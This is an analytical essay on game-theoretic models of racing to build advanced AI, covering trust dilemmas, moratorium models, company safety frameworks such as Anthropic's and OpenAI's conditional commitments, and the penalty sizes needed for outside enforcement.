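*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the trust dilemma through a different argument. It examines the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, in a crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which is disputed. It also assumes that states are well informed and act mainly to secure their own survival. The paper grants both premises and argues that together they make a race extremely dangerous.

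The first danger is war. Superintelligence that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small, or it might instead steal the research to keep pace. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the argument's premises. The state could keep its project secret, which they think unlikely at the scale required. Or its rivals could believe that they might win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

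The second danger is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if it escaped, and it would have to improve so quickly to outclass all its competitors that its makers would have little time to work out how to control it. The third danger is domestic. The few people in charge of such a system would have as great an advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive.

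Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would not build superintelligence if it believed that its rival would not. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (The paper's table, if read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text clearly describes a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state sees even an 11% chance that its rival will hold back. Imperfect verification would therefore be good enough, and they expect little need for enforcement.

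This argument depends largely on the premise that states want only to survive. If that is true, winning matters only as protection against losing. Racing against a restrained rival then brings danger and no benefit, so the game cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. But a government might also want dominance or wealth for its own sake. A decisive military advantage would offer a great deal of both, which would raise T, perhaps above C.

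The premise about military advantage also makes it much worse to trust a rival wrongly. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. In the example, Chinese superintelligence is as bad as extinction, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint, whereas their table implies a threshold of 11%.

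They write that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. The formula above shows that this is only partly right, because the necessary confidence depends on how far C exceeds T. In Gan's example where a lone racer's risk is 35%, mutual restraint is worth two and a half times as much as mutual racing, but each country still needs to be 92% sure that the other will show restraint.

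The dangers also differ in how much they would deter a government. The threat of war depends on a rival discovering the project in time and being willing to attack, so it is more a form of punishment than a risk of the technology. The threat to democracy may not deter leaders who expect to be in control.

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states might trust each other once each had shown it was rational. Proof of rationality isn't enough in a trust dilemma in which each state chooses only once, because racing is a rational reply to a rival that will race.

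### Four regions in a model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow states to value victory and ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to prefer a pause. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by L, which can be greater than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused is always safe.

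The model has four regions, which differ in the outcomes that are stable:

- In "preemption", the only stable outcome is that both race. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In "trust", both racing and both pausing are stable.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.
- In "safe harmony", both pause.

The two states move towards safe harmony when losing control would do more harm, when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when it is less certain who would win. The paper links this uncertainty to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The formulas in its appendix give the following boundaries for two equally capable states.

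| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Preemption | Trust | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | L below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | L below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | L below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

In the first row, if a developer's rival pauses, the developer does best to pause too once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing is best only once losing control is about nine times as bad as winning is good.

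Suppose one state has a lead and, with the values in the first row, wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. Both race if L is below about 1.4, the leader pauses and the laggard races if L is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if L is above 3.6, so there is no trust region. The trust region disappears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%, so in this model mistrust is the main obstacle only between fairly evenly matched states.

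This helps with a disagreement about whether close races favor a truce. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation could let both powers obtain the technology at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Roussel and colleagues, however, write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are nearly even. In their model, two equal states both race if L is below 1.6, and a truce is stable if L is higher.

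The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. They also cite an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. But these researchers were judging how AI would turn out overall, while the 15% in the model is the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. If racing carried a 5% risk, L would have to reach about 2.9, rather than 1.6, for two equal states to sustain a pause.

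Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, to American opinion polls, and to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Most of this evidence shows what researchers and voters feared in 2023 and 2024, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. They themselves conclude that competition still dominates relations between the major powers.

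Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) also hold, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. In their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that this confidence is attainable because governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

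### Racing until someone stops

So far, each side has made a single choice without seeing the other's. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a contest that unfolds over time and find that letting each side observe the other can sometimes remove the bad equilibrium.

Two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone.

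At first the risk of disaster is low, and each firm gains by continuing, whatever the other does. Later the risk is high enough that each would prefer to stop, provided the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh identify the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would want to stop if it knew the rival was stopping at that moment. At this point, the risk has risen to match the rate at which further progress would raise the firm's profits.

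If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, neither ever goes past this point. Suppose both reach it and one stops. Since its rival will never move again, the other firm's best choice is to stop too. Each firm can foresee this response, so each knows that it can end the race by stopping first. In the simple trust dilemma, by contrast, a developer that holds back may be the only one to do so.

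Even with this limit, the race may be very dangerous. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%, and the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 5% a year and doubles annually. Together, the firms would do best to stop when the risk reached 25% a year, after about 2.3 years. But each ignores the harm its progress does to the other's profits, so they continue until the risk reaches 50% a year, after about 3.3 years. The chance that disaster strikes before they stop is then about 48%, compared with 25% if they had stopped at 2.3 years.

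The model also has a lower limit, the point where a firm without competition would stop. Competing firms never stop the race earlier than that. In the example above the two limits are the same, but they differ if a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable. The upper limit rises when profits depend more on being ahead, and both limits fall when the technology is more dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, the threat of restarting could sustain a race beyond the upper limit, though it could also support an earlier stop. A real AI company that paused would still have its chips and staff, and could resume quickly. A rival would therefore learn much less from its pause than a firm in the model learns when another firm stops.

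### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to disaster, because its rival keeps advancing. If the average delay is too long, stopping first isn't worthwhile. There is then an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, although in other equilibria both firms stop.

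If the rates in the paper's main illustration are annual, the critical average delay is 15 years. That is very lenient, but the illustration assumes a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. At 45%, the critical delay would be about 7 years. In this model, greater danger makes a race easier to stop because it lowers the value of continuing to race more than it lowers the value of stopping.

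When detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each prefers the other to stop first. They may both go past the upper limit while they wait. The faster the detection, the less a firm gains by waiting, and the sooner one of them stops.

The last step is to suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop. At this stage of the race, two rational firms would both like to stop, but the result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational.

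| Trust in the rival | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Low | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| Medium | Rational firms stop at once, or neither firm ever stops |
| High | Stopping at once is possible, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

The middle zone resembles the trust dilemma, since both good and bad outcomes are stable. The low zone is worse, because even two rational firms will race to disaster if each doubts the other enough. In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds each assigns to the other being rational. If those odds are three times the zone's lower limit, the chance is at most one in nine.

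At some levels of trust, faster detection can do harm before it helps. The race can end with both firms stopping at an agreed moment, or with one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together. A firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Fast detection shortens that wait, and so reduces the risk of disaster during it, but if both firms wait for the other, neither stops.

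The paper's illustration shows both effects. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, which can be enough for them to stop because racing is so deadly. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can stop together. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they can't, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, and only a large one would be sure to help. This happens at low to intermediate levels of trust, and the delays depend on the paper's invented numbers.

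Two of the paper's extensions weaken the link between danger and restraint. If AI systems remain dangerous after development stops, firms respond to how quickly the risk is growing instead of how high it is. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. They also conjecture that if a second racer adds to the danger, the first firm to stop could encourage its rival to race for longer by making racing safer. This is another reason it matters whether the two developers' risks overlap.

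### What leaders believe about the risk

The main objection to the mistrust view is that the payoffs depend on what leaders believe. Nobody has observed the catastrophe these models describe, so a government's estimate of its probability could be 5% or 50%. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact known to both states, and name differing beliefs as a topic for future work.

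A race can start even if only one country doubts the danger. Suppose that country A puts the risk of racing alone at 35% and country B puts it at 20%, with Gan's other values unchanged. A is then in a trust dilemma and would hold back if B did, but B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race as well. Mutual restraint therefore requires both countries to put the risk above the threshold for a trust dilemma, and each to believe that the other does.

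Leaders may also believe that their own AI would be safer than the rival's, which is the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium". If a country puts the risk at 20% if it races alone and 40% if its rival races alone, its T is 3.2 and its S is 0.4. It still gains by racing against a restrained rival, and it has more to fear from a rival that races. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That same month, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. Their shared concern may do little to make either country hold back.

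Even if both sides believe they are in a trust dilemma, mutual racing remains stable, and each side's racing confirms the other's fears. An essay in Fortune (2026) describes competition over AI as a stag hunt and warns that a breakdown in communication could lead each side to overestimate the threat from the other and escalate.

Talking may not be enough to reverse this. In Gan's example with a lone racer's risk of 35%, a country that intends to race gets 2.45 if it persuades its rival to hold back and 1.0 if it doesn't. A dishonest country therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one, so its rival can learn little from the promise alone. Wagman proposes a pact that would not require trust between the United States and China, with agreed warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce.

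## The case that rivals can hold each other back

Some theorists think that rivals can give each other a reason to keep a pact even without trust. If each side knows that the other would respond to racing by racing too, neither can expect to gain much of a lead by breaking the pact, and both can foresee how dangerous the resulting race would be. Two companies, or two hostile states, might then hold back without a higher authority to enforce the pact.

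Scholars of international relations have long studied this possibility, because states have no common government, a condition these scholars call anarchy. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane attribute much of the cooperation and discord between states to three factors: the interests they share, the weight they give to the future, and the number of players. In the terms used here, shared interests determine how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing, and the weight of the future is the discount factor, δ. The number of players matters because retaliation is harder to direct at one player when there are many. If one of two developers races, the other can respond by racing too, but if one of ten races, the other nine cannot respond in that way without also ending their restraint towards each other.

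Axelrod and Keohane add that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive," and that whether reciprocity succeeds depends on how the parties' disputes are linked and on the institutions in which they negotiate. Two states also quarrelling over trade or chip exports may find it hard to keep those disputes separate from an understanding about AI.

### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. Unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, these two can change speed at any moment, and each sees the other's progress immediately.

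Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability grows at that speed and never falls. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm that keeps racing will therefore eventually pass the threshold.

A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far above it that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still exposed until safety catches up.

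Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits depend on its own position and its rival's. Racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate α, and its rival's racing lowers them at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. In this model, restraint means both firms move along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

### How much danger makes restraint possible

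Suppose that the two firms are level and at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow faster than under restraint, by (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms risk disaster. The hazard may rise as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In Theorem 1, they compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

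| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race; permanent restraint is not stable |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and restraint are stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint is stable; racing whatever happens is not |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if both race than if both hold back, even after accounting for the risk of disaster. Restraint cannot last, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the payoff from mutual racing. The most its rival can do is match it, which doesn't add to the danger because the danger depends only on the leading firm. Neither firm would prefer mutual restraint, though the rest of the world might well prefer it, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

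Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer restraint. A firm gains nothing by breaking it, because its rival starts racing as soon as it does, so the firm never gets a lead and ends up in a mutual race. But mutual racing is stable too. A firm that slows while its rival races on gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, which is more than it would give up if both slowed, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. It also gains safety only while it is ahead. Fast retaliation turns a contest in which each firm would like to get ahead into something like a trust dilemma, much as the grim trigger did for two patient developers.

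Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead and on the threshold would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed. Avoiding the hazard for that time is worth more to the firm than the ground it loses, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate, r, of 3. (The discount rate measures impatience, so a higher r means a lower δ.) The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of a firm's current profit, permanent mutual restraint is worth

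C = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40,

and permanent mutual racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.345.

The denominator is the discount rate minus the growth rate of profits. If the firms race, the hazard is added to it. Two firms that start level with each other, at the threshold, would each be 16% better off if both held back rather than raced.

Suppose one firm is on the threshold and 0.10 ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed of 0.5, the rival closes the gap in 0.2 units of time, and the leader then goes back to racing. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit this way, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival switched to restraint after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.37. So the leader's best choice depends on what it expects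 the rival to do once it catches up.

The time unit in this example is arbitrary, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous AI would have to be. Suppose instead that racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year, that its rival's racing lowers them at 25% a year, and that safety advances at half of racing speed. The cutoffs are then 12.5% and 25% a year. If the annual risk of disaster from racing were 10%, firms that counted only their own profits would not sustain permanent restraint. (In this case the model also requires a discount rate above 25% a year.)

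Restraint also depends on the firms' starting capability. If capability is already far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait, during which the danger continues and profits stop growing. The leader may then prefer to race forever, even if the hazard is high enough that restraint would be stable at the threshold. Companies that wait too long to slow down could therefore lose the chance to hold each other back.

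### Patience and safety progress

Greater patience, faster safety progress and a higher hazard all favour restraint in the model. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the worked example, where the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold.

| Case | Effective hazard | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (r = 3, g = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Restraint or racing |
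| More patient firms (r = 2) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Restraint, but not universal racing |
| Less patient firms (r = 7) | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| Faster safety progress (g = 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Restraint, but not universal racing |

Patience works differently in this model than in the simple repeated game, because firms respond at once and a firm that cheats doesn't gain a round's advantage before its rivals react. Patience matters only because a race becomes more dangerous as it continues, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later danger. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would not affect the comparison.

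Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. It makes a race less dangerous, which lowers the effective hazard from 0.90 to 0.26. But it also reduces what the firms gain by racing, which lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.2, and this effect is stronger. Universal racing can still be an equilibrium when safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself, provided the hazard rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold.

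### What the grim trigger can sustain

The strategies behind Theorem 1 depend only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, not on how they got there. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and neither firm retaliates for past conduct. Firms that remember past conduct can also use a grim trigger, with the threshold as the agreed pace.

In Proposition 3, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that both start at the threshold can sustain permanent restraint if and only if, at every capability level from there upwards, each prefers it to mutual racing. Whenever permanent restraint can be sustained, the grim trigger sustains it. Patience was a separate condition in the simple repeated game, but it isn't here because detection is instant. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a time.

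The result holds for many kinds of profit function, but only if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Then racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that races, so the threat to race is credible, and no other equilibrium is worse for either firm. If the hazard can rise above the cutoff, carrying out the threat may harm the punisher too much. A later section examines this problem.

Memory can also support bargains that are worse for everyone else, so two companies that believed each other's threats would not necessarily use them to keep the public safe. Proposition 2 shows that if a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns advancing into dangerous territory than by showing restraint. Each tolerates its rival's turn because its own will follow. Axelrod's conditions for the repeated prisoner's dilemma rule out this kind of turn-taking.

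Theorem 2 applies to every equilibrium, however elaborate the firms' strategies. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, two firms that start level on the threshold will always race. The less patient firms in the table meet both conditions. The theorem also caps the chance of disaster by any given date if r is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of racing speed. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. It would not accept an equilibrium so dangerous that it was worth less than that.

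### Two firms, a known risk and a single motive

The danger in the model depends on whichever firm is further ahead. With more firms, a single one that never slowed down would put all the others in the position of the leader facing a committed racer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, reports that 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published first. A two-firm model may therefore leave out most of the companies whose restraint matters. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That contest has two main players, but neither government is a profit-maximising firm.

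Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how the hazard rises above it, which real companies do not. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of progress. METR, an outside evaluator with access to extensive non-public data, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

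If a company and its evaluator can disagree about the same evidence, two rivals with less access to each other's work can disagree more. In the worked example, a firm that estimated the effective hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9 would value mutual racing at 0.417 and restraint at 0.40. It would therefore race, and its rival would have to follow, even though the rival believed both would be better off holding back.

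In the model, the firms cannot affect how quickly safety advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, rather than being fixed. If companies can speed up safety research, restraint becomes easier to sustain. But reaching the threshold protects both firms, so each would be tempted to leave the expensive work to the other. Safety research may also need access to the most capable AI systems. In that case, slowing AI development would delay reaching the threshold, and restraint would improve safety less than the model implies.

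The model assumes that firms care only about profit, which probably makes it too pessimistic about some companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (30 November 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In the model, a firm slows first only if the hazard is very high or it expects its rival to join. A pause in releases is weaker than restraint, however, because a company can keep developing models it does not release.

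Amodei also describes a reward for going first that is not in the model. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top," as he calls it, would make restraint less of a disadvantage, but the evidence for it is the account of a chief executive whose company benefits from the reputation. The same essay also contains a motive for racing. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and a developer that believed this would fear more than lost profits if it fell behind.

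### Conditional promises in company policies

A threat to race if a rival races deters the rival only if the rival knows about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a related document, a voluntary framework that describes the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. Some of the commitments in each framework depend on what competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause, which says it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had actually changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause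 drew criticism. In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has moved further from unconditional promises. According to GovAI, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

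The earlier promise was somewhat less firm than it looked. An Anthropic insider wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but declines to do alone. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

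| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
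| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments may already matter. A "highly capable" model is one that meets the threshold for automated research, and in November Anthropic decided that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

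Conditional restraint can be a sound strategy. A developer that holds back whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to hold back themselves, whereas tit for tat rewards restraint and punishes racing. OpenAI's clause works in roughly this way, since the company starts with its requirements in place and may loosen them after a rival's breach. But the clause is a weak deterrent, and it does more to protect OpenAI from being left behind than to discourage racing. OpenAI has promised that its response would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, so a rival would lose little by provoking it. The trigger is also the release of a system, so a rival could race for months inside its own laboratories without setting it off.

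Anthropic's commitments start from the opposite position, because its promise to match careful rivals begins only after it has strong evidence that all of them are being careful. If every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to show that they were being careful without breaking its word. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from this promise, however careful the rest were.

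The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead requires no such evidence of good conduct. It resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and restraint lasts because both firms then hold to the threshold together. Under Anthropic's policy, the obligation can lapse once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the second commitment applies only if competitors' safeguards are strong enough. Neither commitment therefore obliges Anthropic to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, though the company says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

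Both frameworks mainly concern safeguards, not speed. A company can put every promised safeguard in place and still develop as fast as possible. The promises slow development only when the safeguards are not ready in time. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals have done enough, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

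## The case that only an outside enforcer can sustain restraint

Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, but a third party with no power to punish could only give an opinion. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the United States government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

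If only an outside enforcer can sustain restraint, companies cannot rely on threatening each other. A company's promise to hold back as long as its rivals do lapses when one careless rival ignores it, and companies know too little about each other to judge who is being careful. A government can make racing less profitable for all of them, even if they don't trust each other.

### How large a penalty has to be

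The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects the offence. In the running example, racing gains a developer 0.7 if its rival holds back and 0.4 if its rival races. A penalty's effect depends on how it compares with these two gains and on whether it applies to everyone who races.

| Expected penalty | T | C | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
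| None | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 on anyone who races | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 0.8 on anyone who races | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Restraint is always better |
| 0.8 on a developer that races alone | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Trust dilemma |

If the penalty is below 0.4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it is chicken. If neither developer knows which will give way, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses at random whether to race. With a penalty of 0.5, each races two-thirds of the time, and the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example would be about 28%, compared with 20% if exactly one raced and 40% if both did. So a penalty too small to make everyone obey can still reduce the danger, but a developer that obeys may lose the prize to one that doesn't.

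A penalty above 0.7 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, but only if the regulator also penalises developers that race together. A regulator might not do this if it judged each company against normal industry practice, or if it were unwilling to punish every leading company at once. Developers that raced together would then go unpunished, which would leave them in a trust dilemma. If a penalty of 0.8 applied only to lone racers, restraint would be the better choice only for a developer at least 80% sure that its rival would hold back too. A penalty of 2.0 would lower that threshold to about 24%.

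Weak detection makes the necessary fine much larger. If the regulator has a 35% chance of catching a developer that races, the fine must be at least 2.0, which is half the value of strategic control in Gan's example. At 10%, it must be at least 7.0, which the regulator could never collect because a winner would have only 5 in total. The fine must also be larger if the regulator collects it only after the race, because nobody pays after a catastrophe. A lone racer has a 20% chance of causing one, which raises the necessary fine from 2.0 to 2.5 when detection is 35% likely.

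A regulator could instead stop the project. Suppose it catches a lone racer early enough to restore mutual restraint, and the racer loses only the extra cost of racing. The racer's payoff is then 1.9, and the threat of being stopped deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 54%. If the regulator also excluded the racer from the prize, a 23% chance would be enough. The power to stop a project therefore deters racing best when the offender cannot return to the position it would have held had it not raced.

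### Sanctions and rewards in a simulated race

These calculations assume that developers work out their best choice in advance. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) instead use evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. They apply it to a race model from *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier study of when safety needs outside enforcement.

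In each round of the race, a team either takes safety precautions or skips them and advances v times as fast. The prize for finishing first is much larger than the income from any round, and teams that finish together split the prize. If the winner skipped precautions, there is a probability q of a disaster that wipes out all the team's gains.

Two reckless teams finish v times as fast as two careful ones but lose the prize with probability q. They both earn more per round than two careful teams if q is below 1 − 1/v. But a reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so recklessness spreads whenever q is below 1 − 1/(3v). If v is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When q is between them, teams become reckless even though all would earn more if all were careful.

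As defined here, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 67%. Above 67%, it is a trust dilemma, and mistrust prevails until the risk reaches 78%.

Tit for tat does not help in this model when the race is short. A team that uses it against a reckless rival falls behind in the first round, and matching the rival's speed later does not close the gap. Han and colleagues therefore add teams that are always careful and sanction reckless rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. A sanction slows both the rival and the team that imposes it.

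If both slow down by the same amount h, and the race has many rounds, their condition for sanctioners to displace reckless teams is roughly

q > 1 − 1/(3v − 2h).

With v at 1.5 and h at 1, the limit falls from 78% to 60%. The sanctioner gives up all its own progress to cut its rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If h is 1.5, nobody advances, and the limit falls to 33%. Sanctions can therefore work even when the sanctioner loses as much as the offender, whereas in most social dilemmas punishment is useful only if the punisher loses little.

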